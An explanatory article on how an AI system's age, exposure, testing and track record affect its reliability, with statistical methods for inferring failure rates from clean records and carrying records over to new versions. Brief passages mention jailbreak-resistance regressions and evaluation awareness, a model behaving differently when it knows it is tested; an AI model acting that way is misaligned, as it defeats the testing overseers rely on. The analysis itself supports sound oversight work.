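# How the age and track record of an AI system affect its reliability and required oversight

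## What age and track record mean for an AI system

The track record of an AI system is the documented history of its successes and failures, in tests and in use. Engineers, buyers and regulators use it to decide how much to trust the system and how closely to monitor it. A program that has read chest scans for five years without incident usually gets less scrutiny than one introduced last month. This makes sense for a machine such as an aircraft engine, whose design may stay the same for decades. The parts of an AI system rarely go unchanged that long, and they change at different times, so a system can have both old and new parts.

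OpenAI's chat service, ChatGPT, for example, opened to the public in November 2022. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI began using a new model, GPT-6.2, in the ordinary chat window for paying customers. The first GPT-6.2 models had appeared only six days earlier, in OpenAI's tools for office work and programming, according to the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина's *OpenAI запускает GPT-6.2*. OpenAI also set 23 December as the retirement date for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had launched in July. It generally retires models that are two generations back, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). Even someone who knows ChatGPT well after four years of daily use therefore knows almost nothing yet about the model that now writes the answers.

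### Five clocks

At least five clocks run on a system like this, and each bears on a different cause of failure.

Time since release is the measure of age people usually quote, and it probably explains the least. The passage of time doesn't itself make a program better or worse, but it lets users settle into habits and gives attackers longer to look for weaknesses.

Exposure is the amount of use behind a record, counted in tasks, miles, patients or hours. It matters for faults that were present from the first day but appear only in rare situations. Two systems of the same age can have very different exposure. The Polish site GeekWeek reports in *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users. If each user asked one question a week, ChatGPT would handle more requests in that week than a hospital program reading forty scans a day would handle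 in 80,000 years.

The time since an AI system's last change is relevant to faults that the change introduced. A new version can be better on average but worse in particular areas. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 raised the score for understanding images in chat from 47.4% to 71.7%, but GeekWeek also notes slightly more refusals of legitimate requests and a small drop in performance on one category of harmful content. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's admission that it saw regressions in both models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and adjusted their refusals afterwards. A product's name is a poor guide to when the system last changed. In October 2026 OpenAI published a separate safety document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update of two models that kept their names.

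The longer ago an AI system's training data were collected, the more the world is likely to have changed since. The data begin to age before the system is released and continue to age while it is unused, so a model left unused for two years is as outdated as it would be if it had been used every day.

The amount and kind of testing a system has passed is only loosely a measure of age, since it increases with effort rather than time. It provides evidence about faults that testers know how to provoke, in the version they tested. unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) reports that the independent firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points on its index of general ability, against a median of 44 for comparable models, but that the firm tested the version OpenAI sells to software developers, while the chat window runs another. Testing can also draw on earlier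 use. The tests listed in OpenAI's October document include performance in cases that users had flagged, so users' complaints become tests for a later version. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make its behaviour in tests unrepresentative.

### Counting failures and checks

A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly: one scan to read, one trip to drive. The failure rate is the probability of failure per demand, or, for a system that runs continuously, the expected number of failures per hour or mile. A program that misreads 3 scans in 1,000 has a failure rate of 0.003 per demand. For continuous running, *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019), a history of the field, gives a formula from a model that Musa presented in 1987:

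R(τ) = exp(−λτ)

Here λ is the failure intensity, in failures per hour, and R(τ) is the probability that the software runs for τ hours without failing. If a program fails on average once in 100 hours, λ is 0.01. Its chance of running without failure for ten hours is exp(−0.1), about 90%, and for 100 hours it is exp(−1), about 37%. The formula assumes that λ is constant over the period, which becomes doubtful as a system ages.

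A track record also depends on what its keeper counts as a failure, so two honest records of the same system can differ. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines a failure as any deviation from expected performance, and adds that the details depend on the field. For a chat model, a needless refusal is a failure from the user's point of view, even if it harms nobody.

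The operational profile is the mix of situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Reliability engineers include it in their definition of software reliability, which *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* repeats as the probability of failure-free operation for a given time "in a specified environment". РБК-Украина reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 on difficult conversations with teenagers, on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional dependence, the model still broke the company's safety rules in 6 to 9% of them. That is the failure rate for a profile made up entirely of hard cases. The rate in ordinary use is different and depends on the mix of hard and easy cases. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model fails on 8% of hard demands and 0.1% of easy ones. If 1 demand in 100 is hard, it fails on about 0.18% of all demands. If 1 in 10 is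 hard, the same model fails on about 0.89%, five times as often.

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answer. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a model that judges the mood of posts on a social media platform and starts to misjudge them as slang evolves. Slang can change the data by adding words that were not in the training data. It can also change the right answer, as when users start using "sick", a word the training data already contained, as praise. This second kind of drift is harder to notice because the inputs look the same as before.

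Oversight intensity is how much of a system's work is checked, how soon, by whom, and with what power to stop it. It is high in a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan before the patient hears the result, and low in one that audits fifty scans a quarter. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) separate control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which mostly works through governance or later review. Oversight intensity covers both. They also suggest a rough measure, coverage × detection × remediation, for cases where nothing better exists. If reviewers check 20% of a system's outputs, recognise 80% of the errors in them and can correct 90% of those in time, they stop 14.4% of all errors. Full coverage would raise that to 72%. The measure is crude because it treats every error as equally bad, but it shows that even reviewing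 every output stops no errors if the reviewer can't correct them.

Oversight can also lapse without anyone deciding to reduce it. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger to take the wheel if rain blocks the sensors. The plan fails if the owner sends children to school alone in the car, because they can't drive.

### Two opposed expectations

People who expect an older system to be safer have two reasons, which they often confuse. The first is that use exposes faults, which developers then fix. Engineers call the resulting fall in the failure rate reliability growth. The second is that each demand the system handles correctly is some evidence that its failure rate is low, even if nobody repairs anything, though calculation often shows this evidence to be weaker than people hoped. The two reasons conflict slightly, because a repair improves the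 system but also changes it, so part of the evidence is about an earlier version.

There are also two reasons to expect the opposite. An unchanged model loses accuracy as the world comes to differ from its training data, a process known as model ageing. The people who check the system also become less careful when it has seldom failed, so more errors get through even if its failure rate stays the same. For example, suppose reviewers stop 72% of the errors made by the program that misreads 3 scans in 1,000. Fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 then gets a wrong result. If the reviewers' attention slips and they stop only 14.4% of errors, about 2.6 patients in 1,000 get a wrong result, about three times as many.

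Mishra and colleagues class AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems, because developers intend each release to outperform the last, but they also warn of rapid ageing through drift. These expectations are compatible because exposure, which lowers the risk, and the age of the training data, which raises it, can grow at the same time. Which effect is larger depends on how fast the subject changes (printed digits change slowly, slang and fraud change fast) and on whether anybody uses the failures to make repairs. "Better than new" also describes an intention, and a release can fall short of it in places, as the regressions in GPT-6.2 show.

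Language models that run on the vendor's computers may be retired too soon for old age to matter much. They stay available somewhat longer through the interface for software developers than in the chat window, but TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists 11 December 2026 as the end for GPT-5, whose dated version is from August 2025, and for o3, from April 2025. Those are lifespans of 16 and 20 months. Versions that customers had adapted to their own work stop on the same day. These short lifespans limit ageing, but they also limit the track record a model can build. A firm that spent a year learning where GPT-5 fails has to start again with a successor, on the vendor's timetable.

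### The bathtub curve

Reliability engineers have long used a bathtub-shaped curve to describe how the failure rate of many products changes over time. The rate starts high, falls to a low and fairly steady level, and rises again at the end. *Effect of marital status on death rates. Part 2* (2015), a paper on human mortality that borrows the idea, reports that about 5% of computer hard drives fail per year during the first year and a half, 1.4% per year during the next year and a half, and 12% per year after that.

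*Bayesian non-parametric specification of bathtub shaped hazard rate functions* (Arnold, Chukova and Hayakawa, 2023) describes two different processes that can produce a bathtub-shaped failure rate. In one, a single machine is repaired and keeps running. A loading machine in a Swedish mine, for example, broke down often when it was new, seldom in mid-life, and often again when it was old. In the other, some items in a batch have manufacturing defects and fail early, while the rest last until they wear out. Copies of one AI model are identical and share every fault, so use cannot weed out the bad copies. A model's early failures decline only if someone repairs it or keeps it away from the situations it handles badly. Some weeding out does happen among different AI products, since owners withdraw the worst ones early. This makes surviving old products look good on average even if none of them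 has improved.

The left-hand side of the tub carries over to software fairly well. New code has undiscovered faults, and repairs reduce them. *Do System Test Cases Grow Old?* (2013) adds a related argument: a newly written test should fail more often than an old one, because the system has not yet matured to handle the situation it covers. (The paper also notes that the bathtub curve has its doubters even for hardware.)

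The flat bottom of the failure-rate curve needs more careful interpretation for software than for hardware. A hard drive's mid-life failure may be a matter of chance, but software fails when an input triggers a fault that was already there. *The Probabilistic Bounds on the Feasibility of the Defect Prediction Models* (2023) lists causes such as misunderstood specifications and errors in program logic. These do not come and go at random; only the arrival of the triggering input is random. *Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI site, classifies the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car struck a pedestrian in Arizona as a random failure. By the post's own account, however, the car's system had no training for jaywalking, so the fault was present on every earlier trip and caused a failure only when a pedestrian jaywalked. A long flat stretch may mean that few such faults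 remain, or equally that the operational profile has not yet included the inputs that trigger them.

Even at the bottom of the bathtub curve, the failure rate does not reach zero. *Industrial Computing Systems* (2015) splits the failure rate of software into a part that falls as developers repair it and a part that rises as upgrades make the code larger and more complex. The continual changes keep the total above zero. Each upgrade can start a small early-failure period, which is why *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* describes a series of "partly overlapped" bathtubs. Developers may be unable to repair some AI errors. Mishra and colleagues mention models in which an AI system has two streams of failures, one that declines with time and one that stays constant.

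Software does not wear out, so the rise in failures on the right-hand side of the graph applies to it only by analogy. Drift can produce the same rise, but hours of service give almost no warning of it. An engineer can estimate a bearing's life from the hours it has run because it wears with use, whereas a model goes out of date when the conditions around it change. That may happen overnight if a hospital buys a new scanner, or it may not happen for years.

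### Readiness scales

Some organisations sum up age and testing in a single grade. NASA and the American defence research agency DARPA use technology readiness levels to track an invention from idea to operation, and *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) collects variants for algorithms, data, manufacturing and even human users. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) proposes ten levels for machine learning. Level 0 is theory, level 4 a demonstration on real data, level 7 integration into an existing product, level 8 a trial of the final form (for instance in shadow mode, where the model runs on live data but nobody acts on its output), and level 9 deployment with monitoring for drift. A review panel must approve each step, and a card lists the data sources, assumptions and known weak spots. Two of the rules are especially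 relevant to the ChatGPT case. A system gets the level of its least mature part, so four years of service would not raise the level of a product that runs a week-old model, and any change to a deployed version sends it back to level 7 or earlier. The levels record what work a team has done and who approved it, but not how many demands the system has faced or how many it failed. Those counts are needed to work out a failure rate, and no level corresponds to a particular rate. The paper's sample card describes a level 4 program for examining brain tissue, with a reported accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. A thoroughly reviewed program at level 9 could easily be less accurate.

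## What a record without failures proves

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a model that carries out whole tasks by itself, on 10,000 tasks. Its staff check every result and find no failures, so the managers decide to let it handle a million tasks a day. But an agent that fails on 1 task in 10,000 has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a failure. A clean record rules out high failure rates but not low ones. The failure rate people can infer from the record depends on how many tasks it covers and on what they had good reason to believe beforehand.

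### The 3/n bound

Let p be the failure rate per demand, and suppose the demands are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The system handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ exp(−np)

The approximation is good when p is small. If p were 1 in 1,000, the agent would have had a probability of exp(−10), about 1 in 22,000, of completing 10,000 tasks without failure, so nobody needs to take that rate seriously. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting exp(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, and so

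p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n demands without a failure. For the agent it is 3 in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, the agent could therefore fail up to about 300 times a day without contradicting its record. (Anyone who wants 99% confidence has to use 4.6/n, which allows 460 failures a day.)

The 95% is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. It means that if the rate were any higher, a clean record of this length would come up at most 5% of the time. To get a probability for the failure rate itself, one has to use Bayesian inference. This starts from a prior, a distribution that states how likely each failure rate seemed before the record began, and revises it in the light of the record to get a posterior. The simplest prior is the uniform one, in which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.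 After n successes, it gives

P(the next m demands all succeed) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is just over one half. So after 10,000 tasks without failure, the agent has only about an even chance of completing another 10,000 without one, and it would get through that many in the first 15 minutes of its new job. Its chance of completing the first full day without a failure is about 1%, and the expected number of failures on that day is about 100.

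The uniform prior is hard to defend as a description of anybody's beliefs. It implies a 90% probability that the agent fails on more than one task in ten, and no company would have started the trial if it believed that. But anyone who rejects this prior has to choose another, and when failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on that choice.

### Failure rates too low to test for

The 3/n bound becomes a serious obstacle when the acceptable failure rate is tiny. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil airliners, and one of 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor in urban trains. The airliner requirement is less strict than it looks, because over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft it allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and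 each aircraft has many critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini assume that failures arrive at a constant rate about which the observer initially knows nothing. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is then t₀/(t₀ + t), the continuous counterpart of the formula above. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, testers would first have to see a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs could shorten the test, but someone who can test for only a thousand hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours must practically believe the claim before the test starts.

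Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would have to wait for even one failure. A flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers with one computer would wait 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 computers running side by side, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is far too little to estimate the rate well.

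Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and found that developers would have to remove 23 faults before the program met the ten-hour flight target. The last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and developers can only gain confidence that it hasn't by running the program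 for a long time again.

Butler and Finelli allow for an exception. If a system rarely receives demands but testers can simulate them quickly, the test may take a reasonable time. For a system that gets one input a day in use and ten a second in testing, a test to the same standard takes 1.3 years instead of more than a million. Many AI systems are closer to this case than to a flight computer. For example, a program that reads forty scans a day in a hospital could read archived scans far faster. But somebody has to know the right answer for each test, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking the answers often makes testing slower than real operation.

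Testing can support less extreme reliability targets. In IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, the strictest level for systems that act only on demand allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n bound, 30,000 demands without failure would support that claim. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at this level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

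Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced only successful products. If it has succeeded ten times out of ten, the uniform prior gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. Mathematical proofs can help too, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Extremely reliable systems may still exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is difficult to know that a system is so reliable before it has been in service for a very long time.

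### 275 million miles

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI concerns driverless cars. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculates how far a fleet of driverless cars would have to travel to show that it was at least as safe. The fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, which is 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

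No developer at that time had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to a statement by Paddock that Fortune (2016) quoted, and that had taken several years. Paddock added that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. The target also moves further away once fatalities occur, as they would even with good cars. To show a rate 20% better than that of human drivers, the RAND method calls for about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. (Fleets have since grown a great deal, and a later section covers their mileage.)

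The RAND calculation uses only the miles driven. It leaves out simulations, careful design and any separate emergency braking system that engineers have checked thoroughly. It therefore treats a well-engineered car and a carelessly built prototype alike, even though leaving out such evidence looks cautious.

### Updating from two stated beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference includes the earlier evidence without assuming more than it supports. An engineer may be able to justify saying "I am 90% sure the failure rate is below this level", but nobody can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. People who need a complete prior therefore tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve. When the record has few or no failures, the details of that curve can determine the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid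 this by assuming only two statements.

They call the unknown fatality rate per mile X. The claim to be supported is that X is no higher than some bound b, here the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The two prior constraints are:

- With probability θ, the car meets an engineering goal ε, so that X ≤ ε. In their example ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times safer than human drivers.
- X is certainly not below a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre can burst or an engine fail however good the software is.

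Infinitely many priors satisfy both constraints, and the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim once the record is taken into account. For a record without fatalities, this worst-case prior has only two points, with probability θ at ε and the remaining 1 − θ at b (strictly, just above it). A clean record supports the claim most when good cars hardly ever crash and bad cars crash often. The most pessimistic assumption is therefore that a good car only just meets the goal and that a bad car is only just too dangerous, because a bad car like that could easily travel a long way without a fatality.

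Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence in the claim that is compatible with the two beliefs:

P(X ≤ b after n clean miles) = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With θ = 0.9, the odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the record only has to multiply the odds by 2.1. A record of n clean miles multiplies them by about exp((b − ε)n), so 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of the RAND figure. With θ = 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the record has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Even starting odds (θ = 0.5) require about 273 million miles, almost exactly the RAND figure. In this example, ignoring the earlier evidence has much the same effect as giving the car a 50% chance of being a hundred times safer than a human driver.

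The reduction in test miles is justified only if the 90% confidence is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from the history of similar systems that had passed similar checks, or from a safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. They concede that finding support for such strong beliefs needs more research. A developer who claimed 90% confidence because simulations went well would shorten the test by more than 200 million miles without learning anything from the road. The method also can't show that the car's failure rate is below ε, however many failure-free miles it drives, because the stated beliefs include nothing about rates below ε.

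Modest targets require much less testing. A farm robot might have an engineering goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, while its owner wants to claim no more than one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence that the robot meets the engineering goal, the owner needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to support the claim, compared with about 3,000 under the 3/n bound.

Which assumptions are pessimistic also depends on the question, so amateur attempts at caution are risky. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) give an example in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. If an assessor makes the seemingly pessimistic assumption that a program is either perfect or fails on every demand, a single successful test would prove it perfect. Zhao and colleagues likewise find that using the worst-case prior for one measure (say, the expected failure rate) to assess another (confidence in a bound) gives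 a result that is too optimistic.

### What one fatality does

A single fatality weakens the claim far more than losing a few million miles would. In the example with 90% prior confidence, one fatality raises the required mileage from 69 million to about 1.56 billion. For a stricter claim, a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, Zhao and colleagues report that the cars need 3.88 billion miles after one fatality, whereas the same formula gives about 186 million without one.

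The jump is so large because a fatality changes the worst-case prior. The most pessimistic belief is now that a good car is nearly perfect, with a fatality rate at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is overwhelming evidence that this car is one of the bad ones. Restoring confidence then takes many more clean miles.

This makes the result sensitive to the floor, which hardly mattered before. If the floor were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the requirement after one death would be about 920 million miles, not 1.56 billion. Both figures are far above 69 million, so the direction of the effect is clear, but the exact mileage shouldn't be treated as a fact about the car. With 43 fatalities, Zhao and colleagues calculate a requirement of 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the RAND method. They defend the difference as being in the interest of public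 safety. A developer could fairly reply that a prior that includes a possible rate of 10⁻¹⁵ has little relevance to a fleet that has already had dozens of fatal crashes.

### Claims about a limited future

People who decide whether a system may keep running often need to know only whether it is likely to get through the next year without failing. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) shows that a clean record can support this narrower claim much more easily than an estimate of the failure rate. In the paper, a "mishap" is any event the assessor wants to predict, whether a fatal accident or something milder.

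The simplest version starts with a probability, P, that the system has no dangerous faults. A system without such faults never causes a mishap, so the probability of getting through any future period without one is at least P. Mishap-free operation then raises this lower bound. Strigini and Povyakalo published the mathematics in 2013. It again uses a worst-case prior with two points, with probability P at a failure rate of zero and 1 − P at a single rate q. The worst value of q is neither very high nor very low, because past operation would probably have exposed a fault with a high q, and a fault with a very low q will probably stay hidden in the future too. The resulting confidence depends only on P and on the length of the future period relative to the past one.

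With P = 0.9 and a future period five times as long as the past, the probability of no mishap is at least 94%. The worst kind of fault in this case has about a 31% chance of causing a mishap during the past period. Since no mishap happened, the probability that the fault exists falls from 10% to about 7%. If it does exist, it has an 84% chance of causing at least one mishap during the longer future period, so the overall probability of a future mishap is about 6%. With P = 0.5 and a future as long as the past, the same method gives at least an 83% probability of no mishap. The uniform prior gave about 50% for the same record, and the whole difference comes from accepting that the system may be faultless.

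Bishop and colleagues call the length of future operation for which the required confidence holds the confidence horizon, and express it as a multiple of past operation. A multiple of five at a full 95% confidence needs a prior of 0.92. The multiple falls steeply as the prior gets weaker. After one year without a mishap, the horizons are roughly these:

| Prior chance of no dangerous faults | Horizon with a constant fleet | Horizon with a steadily growing fleet |
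|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 years | 17 months |
| 82% | 1 year | 5 months |
| 72% | 6 months | nearly 3 months |
| 50% | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 2 weeks | 1 week |

The times in the right-hand column are shorter because the horizon is measured in exposure, which a growing fleet accumulates faster. When a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the time since production began. The horizon is five times the past exposure, so it ends when total exposure reaches six times its current level. That happens when production has run √6, or about 2.45, times as long as it has so far, which puts the end of the horizon 1.45 times the current production period into the future. After one year the makers can be confident about roughly the next year and a half. If they double production after five years, the horizon drops at once from 7.2 years to 5.8, and then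 grows again.

A sudden change in volume has a more drastic effect. Suppose the agent completed its 10,000 tasks at 100 a day and its owners could justify a prior of 0.92. The horizon would be 50,000 tasks, which would last 500 days at the old rate but only 72 minutes at a million tasks a day.

The same arithmetic suggests a safer way to expand. The owners could let the agent handle 50,000 more tasks, then five times the new total, then five times the total after that. These three steps would take the record past two million tasks, with the full 95% confidence at the start of each step. It is already common practice to run a system on a small scale and expand after each period without mishaps. Bishop and colleagues call this bootstrapping, and their theorems show how large each step can be.

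The argument no longer applies after the first mishap caused by the system's design, because that mishap shows the design has a dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues consider it reasonable to abandon the argument if the mishap happens early. If the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. Abandoning it becomes unreasonable later, since even a car that meets the target will eventually have an accident. A system that fails once in a million demands has a 10% chance of a mishap within the first 100,000 and about a 50% chance within 700,000. After many millions of demands, ordinary statistics can estimate the failure rate, but the method provides no way to assess a system whose first mishap falls between the early period and that point.

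### Can a learned model be faultless?

The prior chance that a system has no dangerous faults is hard to defend when the system relies on machine learning. The longest horizons assume at least 90% confidence that there are none, which would be ambitious even for ordinary software. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Both systems were expensive and carefully checked. A learned model has no detailed design that engineers can compare with its requirements, and Zhao and colleagues say that engineers still cannot prove such models correct, despite intense research.

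Bishop and colleagues agree that a zero failure rate is implausible for a car's main driving functions. They think it could be plausible for a simple safety monitor that watches the main system and can override it, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects that the vehicle is approaching a fixed obstacle too fast. In a mine or a factory, such a monitor might prevent nearly every accident. Ordinary traffic is harder because the dangerous situations are complex and a car that brakes at every possible hazard would be useless.

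For more complex systems they offer a variant. The assessor states a probability P_L that the failure rate is no higher than a small bound q_L, which need not be zero. The probability of getting through T future demands is then at least

P_L × (1 − q_L)^T

before any record exists, and a clean record raises it much as before. This works as long as (1 − q_L)^T stays close to 1, so that a system which meets the bound is itself unlikely to fail during the period. If q_L is one in ten million, the factor is 0.995 over 50,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day it falls to 0.37 after ten days, and the guarantee has become worthless. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues expect the condition to hold at first only for very short periods, although further simulation and verification could raise P_L and lower q_L as the cars drive.

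The agent's owners would still have to justify P_L. Supporting a rate of one in ten million by testing alone would take 30 million tasks without a failure, 3,000 times as many as they have. Unless they have a monitor they can verify separately, or comparable evidence, the figures from the uniform prior are probably more accurate for them than those in the table.

### Demands that are too much alike

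All these calculations assume that demands are independent, but failures often cluster. A car that misjudges one wet road may misjudge the next five, and a program whose internal state has become corrupted may keep failing until someone restarts it. Successes can also cluster when demands are similar. If the agent's 10,000 tasks were 100 different tasks with 100 trivial variations each, the effective n may be closer to 100, which raises the bound from 0.03% to 3%.

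In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extend conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who is not certain that test results are independent. They add a second unknown, the probability of a failure immediately after another failure, which is higher than the overall failure rate when failures cluster. They then look for the worst-case prior as before.

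As tests without failure accumulate, confidence in the claim first rises and then falls towards zero. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000. Even a system that just meets the stricter goal will eventually fail, so it is unlikely to produce a very long clean run. Under the pessimistic alternative, the system is slightly worse than the claim allows, but all the tests succeed or fail together. The probability of a clean run is then about 0.9999, whether it contains ten tests or ten billion. However small the initial doubt, a long enough clean run therefore makes this alternative the better explanation. In practice, this could mean that the tests were all easy, or that the people or programs checking the results missed the failures.

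A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure probability. In one of their examples, the 99% bound after 100,000 tests without failure is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the tests are certainly independent. A 0.35% prior probability that failures cluster raises the bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

The falling figure is the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs, so more evidence can raise it, and it doesn't mean that people should trust a system less with every success. Confidence does not collapse if the system might be faultless, because a faultless system can also produce an endless clean run. A few failures can also help, because a mix of failures and successes shows that the outcomes are not all perfectly correlated. With enough later successes, confidence can then approach certainty, though each failure greatly increases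 the amount of testing required. A record with two isolated failures in ten million tasks may therefore support a stronger conservative claim than a spotless one, because it shows that the tests could produce a failure and that someone could notice it.

### Unfamiliar demands and unnoticed failures

The bound also applies only to the operational profile that produced the record. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's new tasks involves a foreign currency, its trial included none of these, and it gets all of them wrong. It will then fail 1,000 times a day, more than three times the supposed upper limit of 300. If the company had drawn its 10,000 trial tasks at random from the future workload, about ten would have involved foreign currency, and the staff would almost certainly have discovered the problem. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment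 and calculate its reliability in another. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues describe testing learned models against a realistic profile as still in its infancy, and they knew of only two recent studies that explicitly did it.

The calculation also requires the system to stay the same. Bishop and colleagues consider this realistic for a truck in a mine, where the owners avoid changing critical functions. Cars on public roads are upgraded often, so the calculation holds only between upgrades unless there is good evidence that the changes did no harm. Working out how much an old version's record counts as evidence for a new one requires a separate calculation.

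A failure enters the record only if somebody notices it. If staff check every task but recognise only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), and the agent could fail 375 times a day instead of 300. If they check only one task in fifty but miss no failures in the tasks they check, the 10,000 tasks amount to a record of 200. The bound is then 1.5%, or 15,000 failures a day. A company that reduces its checks because the record is good therefore slows the growth of its evidence. At one check in fifty, another 10,000 tasks add no more evidence than 200 fully checked ones, even though a dashboard would show 20,000 tasks and no failures.

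## How much of a record carries over to a new version or setting

If a vendor replaces the model behind the company's agent, the record of 10,000 tasks without a failure belongs to a different system. A similar problem arises when the system stays the same but its work changes, as when a driverless car moves from a dry city to a snowy one. Usually only part of the record still counts, and how much depends mainly on how sure the company can be that the change did no harm.

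### Two failure rates instead of one

Zhao and colleagues turn this into a calculation by giving the old and new situations separate failure rates. Call the old version (or city) A and the new one B, and let X and Y be their unknown fatality rates per mile. The assessor's beliefs about A are the same as in the single-system method, with 90% confidence (θ = 0.9) that X is no higher than the engineering goal ε, a hundred times better than human drivers. One further belief connects the two versions:

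P(Y ≤ X) = φ

φ is the assessor's confidence, before B has driven at all, that B is no worse than A. The goal is to show with 95% confidence that Y is no higher than b, the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

Many priors fit these beliefs. The most pessimistic one consists of three scenarios:

- **Both good**, with probability θ + φ − 1. A and B only just meet the engineering goal.
- **Both bad**, with probability 1 − θ. A and B are only just too dangerous, with a rate of b.
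- **Only A good**, with probability 1 − φ. A is nearly perfect, at the floor f of 10⁻¹⁵, and B is only just too dangerous.

After n_A clean miles in A and n_B in B, the scenarios have these weights:

both good: (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)

both bad: (1 − θ)(1 − b)^(n_A + n_B)

only A good: (1 − φ)(1 − f)^n_A (1 − b)^n_B

The guaranteed confidence in B is the weight of "both good" divided by the sum of all three. (If φ is no higher than 1 − θ, the guarantee is zero whatever the record.)

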